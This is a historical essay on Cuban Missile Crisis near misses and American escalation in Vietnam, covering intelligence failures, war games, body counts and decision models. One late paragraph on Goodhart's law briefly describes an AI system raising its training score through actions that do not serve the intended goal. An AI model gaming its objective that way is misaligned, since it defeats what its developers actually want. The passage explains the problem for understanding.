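Before the crisis, the Air Force had scheduled a test flight of an Atlas long-range missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When the alert began, crews fitted nuclear warheads to the surrounding missiles but not to the test missile, which they launched over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October. According to Scott Sagan, whom Michael Krepon quotes in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the launch went ahead without further orders from Washington, and senior leaders there did not know about it. Krepon points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962, which made it less likely that anyone there would see the launch and misread it.

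On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person. He fired and sounded the alarm, and guards at airfields across the region ran out to look for saboteurs. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the bell for nuclear war rang by mistake. Pilots ran to their aircraft and were heading down the runway when an officer drove out and stopped them. Officials in Washington can hardly have had time to hear of the mistake, let alone correct it.

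Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) explains that a satellite had come over the horizon just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. Another facility normally told the operators when to expect satellites, but it was busy that day watching for a Soviet missile test.

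### Two U-2 flights on 27 October

Both superpowers were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and American U-2s flew to the North Pole to collect radioactive samples from the Soviet tests. Nobody suspended these flights when the crisis began. Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and at about noon, when he should have been landing, he entered Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. Two American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles then took off from Alaska to guide him home and keep the Soviet planes away.

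According to the National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents, SAC followed the chase by listening to Soviet air-defence signals, but could not tell Maultsby this because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators told him to turn left until he could see Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace and glided to an airstrip in Alaska. McNamara learned that the plane was missing at 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border, and told Kennedy four minutes later. McNamara then recalled a second U-2 already on its way to the Pole and cancelled the remaining flights.

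Katzenstein writes that the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment, but according to the National Security Archive they were unable to shoot the plane down. If the second version is right, Soviet restraint did not save Maultsby. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy remarked that "there is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word". Glaeser thinks Kennedy's remark misses the point, because Maultsby was flying a scheduled mission that changed circumstances had made dangerous. The flight fits Allison's Model II better than most of the examples in Allison's paper.

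That morning Major Rudolf Anderson was flying another U-2 over Cuba. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dragon Lady Down* (2021), Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the events from Soviet officers' accounts. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had decided the night before to use all his anti-aircraft weapons if the Americans attacked. At about eight in the morning, when no attack had come, he told his troops to fire only if the enemy struck directly. Soon after nine, radar picked up Anderson's plane, and for over an hour Soviet officers watched it cross the island photographing their positions. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest after a sleepless night, and his deputies, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, could not reach him.

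The generals decided to shoot. Anderson had just flown over nuclear cruise missiles that Soviet troops had moved to within 15 miles of Guantánamo, and they feared that his photographs would be in Washington within hours. Garbuz recalled, in an account published by the National Security Archive (2008), that they could not reach Moscow in time either, and that Grechko said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves." Two anti-aircraft missiles brought down the plane and killed Anderson. The generals knew they were breaking an order, but their decision was understandable because they expected an invasion and Pliyev himself had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes.

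SAC had some warning as well. An American ship off Cuba had picked up Soviet air-defence radar shortly after midnight, a sign that the batteries were preparing to fire on reconnaissance planes. The other three U-2 flights planned for that day did not take place, but SAC let Anderson's go ahead.

In Washington, Kennedy called the shootdown "much [more] of an escalation by them", and he and McNamara could not reconcile it with Khrushchev's offer of the night before. Military advisers urged him to bomb at least the battery responsible, but he decided not to. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), the Soviet ambassador reported that Robert Kennedy had warned him on the night of the shootdown that the military wanted to "respond to fire with fire" and that the government would have to agree.

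Khrushchev was also confused, and thought at first that Castro had ordered the Soviet troops to fire, according to *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995). Plokhy argues that fear of losing control became a key factor in Khrushchev's decision to settle. The attack, which might have started a war, therefore seems to have helped end the crisis. The Soviet defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, told Pliyev only that he had been "too hasty". That evening Malinovsky (1962) ordered him to keep his fighters on the ground too, so that they would not collide with American planes.

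### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 24 October the Navy announced that its ships would drop four or five "harmless explosive sound signals" to tell a submarine to surface. The State Department passed this on to Moscow, but the Soviet captains later told the National Security Archive (2012) that the message never reached them. The captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack made a hole in the hull.

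On 27 October American destroyers found the submarine B-59, under Captain Valentin Savitsky, and began to drop practice depth charges. McNamara had forbidden live ammunition, but the crew could not know that. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius and men were fainting. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intelligence team on board, said the explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. His account, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, differs from two others on when Savitsky lost his temper and what followed. Those accounts are by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was travelling on B-59.

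| | What Savitsky did | What prevented an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Orlov** | While still submerged, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready | Talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, then chose to surface |
| **Ketov** | After surfacing, took American gunfire and searchlights for an attack and ordered a dive and the nuclear torpedo | A signaller blocked the stairway; Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |
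| **Arkhipov** | After surfacing, was blinded by searchlights and could give no orders | Recovered his sight and saw that the shots were going past the boat |

None of these witnesses is ideal. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov did not see what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did see it, but he had a reputation to protect. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he called the first newspaper story about the torpedo part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He did not mention his own role, but he described a hypothetical case in which a captain under fire dives at once and nobody asks afterward whether the plane was really shooting at the boat. The National Security Archive (2022) reads this as an implicit confirmation. It adds that two more officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo,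 although they had not been on the tower either. The captains' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident.

In the popular version, which Krepon repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire and Arkhipov vetoed it, but nobody in the table describes a vote. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, but how close Savitsky came to firing is much less certain. In Orlov's version the order reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, while in Ketov's it never left the tower.

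Kennedy worried about submarines during the crisis and wanted any first clash to be with almost anything else. But he did not know about their nuclear torpedoes, so he could not weigh that risk when he approved the blockade. The danger continued after the settlement. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the US Navy forced another submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to surface on 31 October.

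### The weapons and troops that Washington missed

About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. Glaeser says the Americans expected a couple of thousand, while Katzenstein gives 10,000 and Allison's 1968 paper gives 20,000. The troops also had roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and Washington knew almost nothing about them. If the blockade failed, the Americans planned to bomb Cuba for about six days and then land more than 90,000 soldiers.

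McNamara learned the real figures at a conference in Havana in 1992 and had to grab the table to steady himself. He put the probability that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99 per cent.

That number depends on what Pliyev's men would have done. Katzenstein says that the local commander controlled the tactical weapons for several days, but Kramer's evidence contradicts this. In September Malinovsky had considered letting Pliyev use them against an invasion if Pliyev lost contact with Moscow, but he never signed the order. On 22 and 25 October Malinovsky sent cables forbidding any nuclear use without Moscow's permission. On 26 October Pliyev asked for permission to prepare the weapons for launch and to move the warheads closer to the missiles. Moscow refused both requests.

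Glaeser's distinction between the authority to fire and the ability to fire helps reconcile the two accounts. Pliyev had no authority to fire the weapons, but they had no technical locks, so he could have fired them if enough officers along the chain of command had cooperated. Kramer concludes that the procedures held up well, and he is right about the weapons in Cuba, but he was writing in the spring of 1995, a few months before the first newspaper report about B-59. Grechko and Garbuz had also ignored a direct order on 27 October, before any bombs had fallen, so it would be rash to assume that every officer would have obeyed the nuclear ban during an invasion. But nobody can put the chance that one of them would have broken it at 99 in 100.

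### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used these incidents to test two theories about dangerous technology. High-reliability theorists believe that good design and management can prevent serious accidents even in hazardous work. According to a review of the book, their standard example is the American aircraft carrier. Perrow's normal-accident theory holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop the process.

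The Moorestown alarm illustrates complex interaction. A test tape, a passing satellite and a reassigned warning station were each harmless, but together they looked like an attack on Florida. Extra safeguards can also create such combinations. At Volk Field, the alarm that sent the pilots to their planes was meant to protect the nuclear force.

Sagan found strong evidence for both theories. According to Katzenstein, he sided with Perrow because organisations actively resist learning from their mistakes, whereas high-reliability theory requires them to learn. Maultsby's flight supports this view. The Air Force investigated it at McNamara's request but had still not published the results 46 years later, and its official history of Maultsby's unit calls the flight "100 per cent successful". The Soviet submarine captains likewise tried to keep the B-59 story quiet for almost 40 years. Secrecy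 protected careers and reputations, but also kept other crews from learning what had gone wrong.

Some of the incidents fit Perrow's theory less well. The missile test and the polar flights were routines that nobody had thought to cancel. A list of scheduled launches and flights near Soviet territory might have caught both, and high-reliability theorists would recommend that kind of remedy. The shootdown over Cuba happened because two generals knowingly broke the order, so it involved no mysterious interaction. The coupling was also often looser than the theory requires. An officer had time to drive onto a runway, and Savitsky had time to talk to Arkhipov.

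Accidents that did not happen are also a poor test of Perrow's theory. His supporters can take a disaster as confirmation and still explain a near miss as luck. A fair test would require someone to say beforehand how many near misses a safe organisation should have. Sagan's evidence is most convincing on a narrower point, that Kennedy did not have "unchallenged final control over U.S. nuclear weapons".

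### Restraint by the leaders and by others

One can also read the same events as a success. Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death. Khrushchev pulled back ships that were approaching the blockade line, refused Pliyev's requests and gave up the missiles when he thought he was losing control of events. When either man knew about a danger and had time to respond, he usually chose the more cautious course.

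This is true, and it should count against any account in which the two governments were simply swept along by events. But it applies mainly to the shootdown over Cuba and to Pliyev's requests. Kennedy heard about Maultsby only after the plane had left Soviet airspace, and neither leader took part in what happened on B-59 or at Volk Field. The people who showed restraint there were acting on local judgement, as Grechko and Garbuz were. Glaeser says local decisions can steady a situation as well as upset it. He thinks perfect central control would require soldiers who behaved like automatons, and it is an open question whether a machine would have shown the same restraint.

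The leaders might also have stopped being cautious. Glaeser believes that if Khrushchev had refused to back down, pressure from voters and advisers would more likely than not have led Kennedy to invade. Kennedy's willingness to trade away the missiles in Turkey suggests that he would have looked hard for another way out. Still, the air attack could have begun within days, and it would have put many more officers in the position of Grechko and Savitsky.

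### Near misses and probability

The number of such incidents is not enough to establish how likely nuclear war was, because the answer depends almost entirely on the chance that each would lead to war. Suppose there were six, each with the same independent chance *p* of doing so. The chance of at least one war is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶, which is about 6 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 47 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. Nobody has observed *p*, and the fact that all six ended safely hardly narrows it down. Even if *p* were 40 per cent, all six would end safely about one time in twenty.

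Longer periods without a large nuclear war don't help much in estimating the risk. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that the probability of such a war is about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 76 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, nearly three times the risk, the chance is still 45 per cent. The absence of a large nuclear war since 1945 is therefore compatible with quite different levels of danger. The historical record is also subject to a selection problem, because few historians might have survived a general nuclear war.

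The real incidents were not independent, and some were more dangerous than others. Three happened on the same day under the same alert. The pilots at Volk Field were thousands of miles from any Soviet target, so several more things would have had to go wrong. Savitsky, however, had American warships within reach. Even a nuclear torpedo would not have made general war certain, though McNamara later said that no one should expect the United States to have held back its own nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Some veterans say a missile crew on Okinawa received a mistaken launch order on the same night, but Glaeser notes that no document has turned up to confirm it.

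A single near miss can also support opposite conclusions. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs began the steps towards detonation. Three safety mechanisms failed, and the fourth, a switch, held. An engineer might say that the design worked, because the fourth mechanism was there in case the others failed. But Katzenstein adds that the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next two decades. That record tells us more about the danger than the near miss alone, because it shows how often one part of the system failed. No such record exists for most of the events of October 1962.

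### The hotline and the warhead locks

During the crisis Khrushchev announced his demand about the missiles in Turkey over Radio Moscow. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, so that their leaders could exchange messages quickly and privately. A leader could now explain that he had not ordered a local act, so the other was less likely to mistake it for his decision.

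But a hotline lets leaders explain only the events they know about. By the time McNamara heard of Maultsby's flight, the plane had left Soviet airspace, so a hotline call would have come too late to warn Moscow. Malinovsky's written report on the shootdown over Cuba is timed more than sixteen hours after the event. If Kennedy had been able to ask Khrushchev about it that afternoon, Khrushchev might have blamed Castro. The hotline needed faster reporting inside each government to be of much use.

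Electronic locks address a different danger, that someone with a nuclear weapon will use it without permission. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon until it receives a code from higher command. Kramer thinks the crisis taught Moscow that it needed such devices as well as strict rules, especially for weapons abroad. The crisis also made Soviet leaders more determined to keep sole control of the warheads they stored in Eastern Europe. In East Germany, special Soviet troops ran all of the roughly sixteen storage sites, and the East German government had no say in them.

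Locks on nuclear weapons may leave a crew that has lost contact with its commanders unable to retaliate. Glaeser points out that nuclear forces delegate the ability to fire partly for this reason. Some officers disliked accepting this risk in exchange for tighter control. According to Katzenstein, the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for almost twenty years, despite a 1962 presidential order to create a more secure system.

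Neither change addressed false warnings. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system, and his radar operators could see nothing, so he treated the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for an error in his logbook.

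## The Vietnam War: small steps and misleading reports

The missile crisis lasted less than two weeks, but the American escalation in Vietnam took most of a decade, so presidents could read about the results of one step before they took the next. Some of those reports were badly misleading. But officials also received forecasts that turned out to be nearly right, and historians disagree about whether better reports would have changed the decisions.

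### From advisers to half a million troops

In 1954, after Vietnamese communists had defeated the French, an agreement at Geneva divided the country into a communist North, governed from Hanoi, and a non-communist South, governed from Saigon. By 1961 communist guerrillas in the South, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, were gaining ground with the North's help. That November Kennedy turned down a proposal to send about 8,000 combat troops but sent many more advisers. The Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the war, leaked in 1971. The New York Times, summarising them, said that Kennedy had turned a "limited-risk gamble" into a "broad commitment". That commitment left Johnson to choose between expanding the war and withdrawing.

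In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals, with American encouragement, overthrew and killed the country's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Saigon had seven governments during 1964, by Ford's count in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. By that spring, the historian Fredrik Logevall writes in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, President Johnson's advisers agreed that money, equipment and advice no longer had a reasonable chance of saving the South. They hoped to delay any escalation until after the November election.

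On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American helicopter base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara* reproduces the paper in which Bundy then proposed "sustained reprisal", a continuing air campaign against the North. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March. Six days later about 3,500 marines landed to guard the air base at Da Nang, and in early April Johnson allowed them to attack. Each step created a reason for the next, because the bombers needed an airfield, the airfield needed guards, and commanders thought the guards should do more than defend it.

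Defense Department counts, rounded to the nearest hundred, show how the force grew.

| End of year | American troops in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| **1961** | 3,200 |
| **1962** | 11,300 |
| **1963** | 16,300 |
| **1964** | 23,300 |
| **1965** | 184,300 |
| **1966** | 385,300 |
| **1967** | 485,600 |
| **1968** | 536,100 |

The number of US troops in Vietnam peaked at about 543,000 in April 1969. It grew almost eightfold in 1965 alone, so the common description of a slow slide into war fits the years before 1965 better than 1965 itself.

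### The Tonkin Gulf reports

In the summer of 1964, South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the North's coast by boat under an American plan. American destroyers were patrolling the same coast, partly to listen to North Vietnamese radio and radar. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had warned commanders that the patrols were in danger, according to *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history Hanyok wrote inside the agency. Officials in Washington did not expect Hanoi to connect the patrols with the raids. On 2 August, after a raid on an island near the route of the destroyer *Maddox*, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the ship. Johnson sent a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, to join the *Maddox*, and the raids continued.

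On the evening of 4 August a Marine listening post in South Vietnam warned the destroyers that an attack was imminent. It had intercepted an order for three boats to get ready for "military operations". The order named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a long journey. A Navy station in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling a damaged boat. But it gave its report a lower priority, and the report came out about two hours after the shooting stopped.

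The crews therefore expected an attack. When shapes came and went on the radar in rough weather, the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, and the ships reported over two dozen torpedoes. The ships' officers later realised that the sonar had picked up the noise of the destroyers' own sharp turns. Pilots overhead saw no boats. Within an hour after the action ended, Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, reported that it left "many doubts".

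By two that afternoon in Washington, Johnson had approved air strikes in retaliation. About half an hour later, as doubts were spreading, the NSA issued a translation that seemed to confirm the attack. In it the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two planes and said they had "sacrificed two ships". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs took two of their five pieces of evidence for an attack from this document. But the station in the Philippines had translated the crucial words as "two comrades". According to Hanyok, the NSA had also joined two separate messages, and the North Vietnamese must have written the first at about the time the destroyers opened fire, too early to report losses in that battle. That message probably described the fight on 2 August.

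Hanyok concluded that there was no attack on 4 August, and that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging boats from the earlier battle. He also accused NSA staff of deliberately selecting evidence. Of 59 relevant reports and translations, only six appeared in the agency's official chronology that October, and all six could suggest hostile intent. He found no sign that the White House had asked for this, and thinks the staff believed the Navy and explained away whatever contradicted it.

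In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), its policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that the attack had not happened but denied that the agency had been selective with the intercepts. He argued that the chronology was an internal document, that other agencies had received all the intercepts, and that even Johnson knew of the doubt over "ships" and "comrades". Johnson's memoirs support the last point. Giles also claimed that from 5 August the NSA had consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive. Hanyok has the better evidence on this point, because he quotes a summary from that week in which the agency said the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought a planned battle.

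The first mistakes are easy to understand, because the analysts worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. One of them remembered the decision to link the message to that night's battle as a kind of coin toss. Fatigue cannot explain the October chronology, which the agency had two months to prepare. The agency kept Hanyok's 2001 article classified for more than four years, and History News Network cites a report that senior officials feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war.

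On 7 August Congress authorised Johnson to use force in the region, by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge Bundy's brother, had drafted a resolution two months earlier. The administration already wanted to use it, and the false report provided an occasion. Six weeks later two other destroyers had much the same experience. They fired almost 300 rounds and claimed as many as five boats, but searchers found no wreckage. This time Johnson did not retaliate. He already had the resolution, and his advisers were still waiting for the election.

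### What the estimates and war games predicted

In late 1962 CIA analysts drafted an estimate that listed South Vietnam's "very great weaknesses", including poor leadership and low morale. McCone, the agency's director, sent it back and told them to consult people who really knew the country. He named officials responsible for the policy, who said things were going well. The version McCone approved in April 1963 said that "communist progress has been blunted". Less than four weeks later, riots in Hue began the chain of events that ended in Diem's murder. McCone later said he regretted his part in weakening the draft.

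Ford, who worked for the CIA office that produced the estimates, describes several later warnings. In February 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry, on the theory that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, would not want to lose his factories. Officials from State, Defense and the CIA studied the idea for about two weeks and mostly rejected it. They thought Hanoi cared more about uniting Vietnam than about its factories and would escalate in response. They also warned that the United States would have trouble finding "a graceful way out" if the bombing failed, but their report had no effect on the plans.

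That April the Joint Chiefs ran a war game called SIGMA I-64. Officers and officials played the two sides, and the American team bombed the North. By the end the North had taken heavy damage but was still fighting, and the American team could either risk war with China or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that the game was rigged. More senior officials played a second version in September, with a similar result.

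Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found much the same result throughout the series, which ran from 1962 to 1967 with different players and rules. After the first game, the team playing the communists said it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to aim only to avoid losing. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked Rusk why they were considering bombing when a recent game had shown that it was ineffective. But McNamara and McGeorge Bundy were among those who disparaged the games, and Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson.

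A war game cannot prove how a real enemy will behave, because its outcome depends on what the players and umpires assume. The games and the estimates were also not independent, since intelligence officers took part in both, so they don't amount to a dozen separate warnings. Ford also chose episodes he had been involved in, and in most of them his side was right. Still, the doubts were specific and came from people with access to the secret evidence, and some supporters of the bombing shared them. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, the civilian officials who preferred gradual pressure on Hanoi had less confidence than the Joint Chiefs that any pressure would work, and one assessment gave it "some faint hope".

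In June 1964 Johnson asked whether losing South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours like a row of dominoes. The CIA's Board of National Estimates thought that probably none would fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. About ten weeks before he asked, Johnson had approved a policy that assumed the opposite.

### The decision of July 1965

On 24 March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to quantify US aims in South Vietnam. His draft, *Annex-Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965), gave 70 per cent to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat", 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

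These are one official's rough figures, not measurements, but they help to explain why the United States found it so hard to stop. If a country's main aim is to protect its reputation, each new commitment makes defeat more damaging. Losing after sending 500,000 soldiers is more humiliating than losing after sending 23,000 advisers.

Ball had made this argument the previous October, in a 67-page memorandum against the bombing. He compared the war to riding a tiger and warned that "we cannot be sure of picking the place to dismount". He recalled that Rusk and McGeorge Bundy treated the memorandum as a distraction from the question of how to win. On 1 July 1965 he told Johnson that once the United States had suffered large casualties, it could not stop short of complete success without national humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than success. The website Famous Trials, which reproduces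 the passage, says that "humiliation" or similar wording appears in countless memoranda from those months. McNaughton also feared humiliation, but Ball saw it as a reason to get out early.

McCone, who wanted heavier bombing, objected too. On 2 April he had predicted that ground troops would lead to "an ever-increasing commitment of US personnel" without much better chances of victory, because the planned bombing was too light to force Hanoi to give in. He left the government at the end of the month.

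In June the American commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, had asked for enough troops to bring the total to 44 American and allied battalions, up from the 17 that officials had agreed on in April. *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*, a part of the Pentagon Papers, describes the argument that followed as less about strategy than about objectives. Once officials had ruled out both leaving and accepting a stalemate, 44 battalions made more sense than 17. McNamara recommended sending them and calling up reservists. Johnson agreed to send the troops but not to call up the reservists, which would have shown the public how large the war was going to be. On 28 July he announced an increase from 75,000 men to 125,000, promised more if needed, and told reporters that this was no change of policy.

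### Organisations that did what they knew how to do

Robert Komer (1972) asked in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* why such a huge effort achieved so little. He had run the American side of pacification, the programme to protect villages and win support for the government in Saigon. He found that official policy had called for a mixture of military and political measures from the start, but that the agencies mostly did what they had always done. The Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Russians in Central Europe, so it looked for large enemy units to destroy. Air Force officers were eager to show that strategic bombing would work even in this kind of war. The State Department went on treating Saigon as a normal sovereign ally while its government was falling apart. American advisers trained the South Vietnamese army to fight in the American style.

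No large agency was responsible for pacification, so nobody powerful argued for it, and it remained small until 1967. The agencies were also slow to learn from their mistakes, because most Americans served short tours and took what they had learned home with them, and officers had little to gain by departing from standard methods.

This matches Allison's Model II almost entirely, including his claim that programmes outlive their usefulness. Komer's evidence is strong on how the Americans fought, but he had reasons to favour his own programme, and he admitted that his view was somewhat parochial. He also acknowledged that the incapacity of the governments in Saigon may have been the greatest obstacle, and no reform of the Pentagon would have removed it. His account helps explain why an army trained for Europe would probably fight badly in a jungle, but it doesn't explain why a president decided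 to send it there.

### Body counts and enemy strength

Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi and the Viet Cong could replace them. The war had no front line, so commanders could not use captured territory to show progress and counted enemy dead instead. This body count was a proxy measure, a number used in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

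Officers knew that superiors judged them by the body count. Units guessed, counted the same bodies twice or included dead civilians. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and about two thirds replied. Of those who replied, about 61 per cent said that units often inflated the count, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid way to measure progress. They answered in 1974, when the war had already gone badly, so some may have remembered more scepticism than they had felt, but their own commands had produced the counts.

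Attrition would have failed even if the count of enemy dead had been honest. Komer notes that the enemy could limit its losses by avoiding battle or retreating across a border, and could replace many of its dead. Civilian analysts in McNamara's department found that the enemy started most of the fighting, and so largely decided how many men it would lose. They found this flaw in the strategy by using numbers carefully, which complicates the familiar story that McNamara lost the war by trusting statistics. By 1967 he doubted that either bombing or attrition could win the war.

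Attrition also depended on how many enemies there were to begin with. In 1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the enemy had roughly 600,000 people under arms or in support, about twice the military's figure. Much of the difference was in the count of part-time village militia. Westmoreland's staff said that the militia were mostly old people, women and boys with few weapons, and that adding them would make a shrinking enemy force appear to have doubled. CIA analysts replied that the militia planted many of the mines and traps that were killing Americans.

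Either definition might have been defensible if everyone had explained it and used it consistently. But in August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, objected in a cable that a higher total would spoil the picture of success the command had been giving the press. In September the CIA gave way and left the militia out of the total. At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. They suffered heavy losses, but the attacks shocked an American public that had been hearing of steady progress. In 1982 CBS accused Westmoreland of leading a conspiracy to hide the enemy's strength. He sued for libel but dropped the case before the jury decided.

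The phrase "McNamara fallacy" comes from the pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who used it in 1972 in a study for business executives. He described four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Next they assume that what they cannot easily measure is unimportant, and finally that it does not exist. The outcome in Vietnam depended largely on the loyalty of villagers and Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting, which were among the hardest things to measure.

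Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Pimentel's (2025) essay on McNamara applies it to the body counts. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into several types and linked them to AI. Developers usually train an AI system to raise a score that stands for what they want. The harder the system pushes to raise the score, the more likely it is to reach situations where the score no longer tracks the goal, or to find actions that raise the score without serving the goal. An officer who reported dead villagers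 as dead guerrillas raised the body count in this second way.

### Why a failed step can look worth repeating

Misleading reports can lead officials to take a series of steps that each seem sensible but are not worth taking. Suppose that one more step in a war brings a certain loss of 10, and officials think it has a 30 per cent chance of averting a loss of 50. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the step seems worth taking. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the expected benefit is only 2.5, and officials who knew this would not take the step.

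Now suppose that the step fails but reports from the field keep the estimate at 30 per cent. The officials make no mistake in arithmetic when they value the next step at 15 again, and each step after that. After five failed steps they have lost 50, as much as they were trying to avoid losing, and they still face the original loss.

Honest reports would help, but slowly. Suppose officials think there is an 80 per cent probability that a step's chance of success is 30 per cent, and a 20 per cent probability that it is 5 per cent. Their average estimate is 25 per cent, so the first step looks worth 12.5. Each failure makes the lower figure more credible, because a step would fail 95 per cent of the time if that figure were right and only 70 per cent of the time if the higher one were. The next step looks worth 11.8 after one failure, 11.1 after two, 10.2 after three and 9.3 after four. The officials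 stop there, having spent 40. Learning only from their own failures saves them one step out of five. They would have saved far more by listening at the start to someone with good reasons to think the chance was 5 per cent.

The stakes can rise as well. At the outset, a step sacrifices 10 for a chance to avert a loss of 50, so it is worth taking if that chance exceeds 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the stakes are mostly reputation, as McNaughton thought, each step may add to the eventual loss. Once the loss has grown to 100, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. At 200, a step would break even at its true 5 per cent chance of success.

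### The stalemate machine and the system that worked

All of this assumes that leaders believed the step had a fair chance of working. Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, argued that at the main turning points they did not. Ellsberg, who had written about critical risk in 1960, later worked for McNaughton at the Pentagon and leaked the Pentagon Papers. In his main essay on the war, whose original version Kirkus Reviews dates to 1971, he attacked the idea that presidents had wandered into a quagmire through steps that each seemed likely to succeed but only took them deeper.

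Ellsberg thought presidents from 1950 to 1968 had behaved as if they followed a few rules. The first was not to lose South Vietnam to the communists before the next election. The second was to avoid drastic measures, such as bombing the North, sending combat troops, calling up reserves, invading the North and using nuclear weapons, unless the first rule required one. In a crisis, a president would break only as many of these restrictions as he needed to make defeat in the next six months very unlikely. He would try to win only as far as the other rules allowed. Ellsberg called this pattern a stalemate machine because presidents used enough force to avoid losing but not enough to win.

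In this account, the optimistic reports came after the decision to escalate. In a crisis, a president would receive gloomy private advice, escalate, and promise the public that things would improve. As agencies carried out the new programme, their reports gradually moved closer to what the president had said, and early signs from the battlefield seemed to support him. Officials then became sincerely optimistic, adopted larger aims and tolerated higher costs until the next crisis. Throughout, the intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Hanoi would match each American increase.

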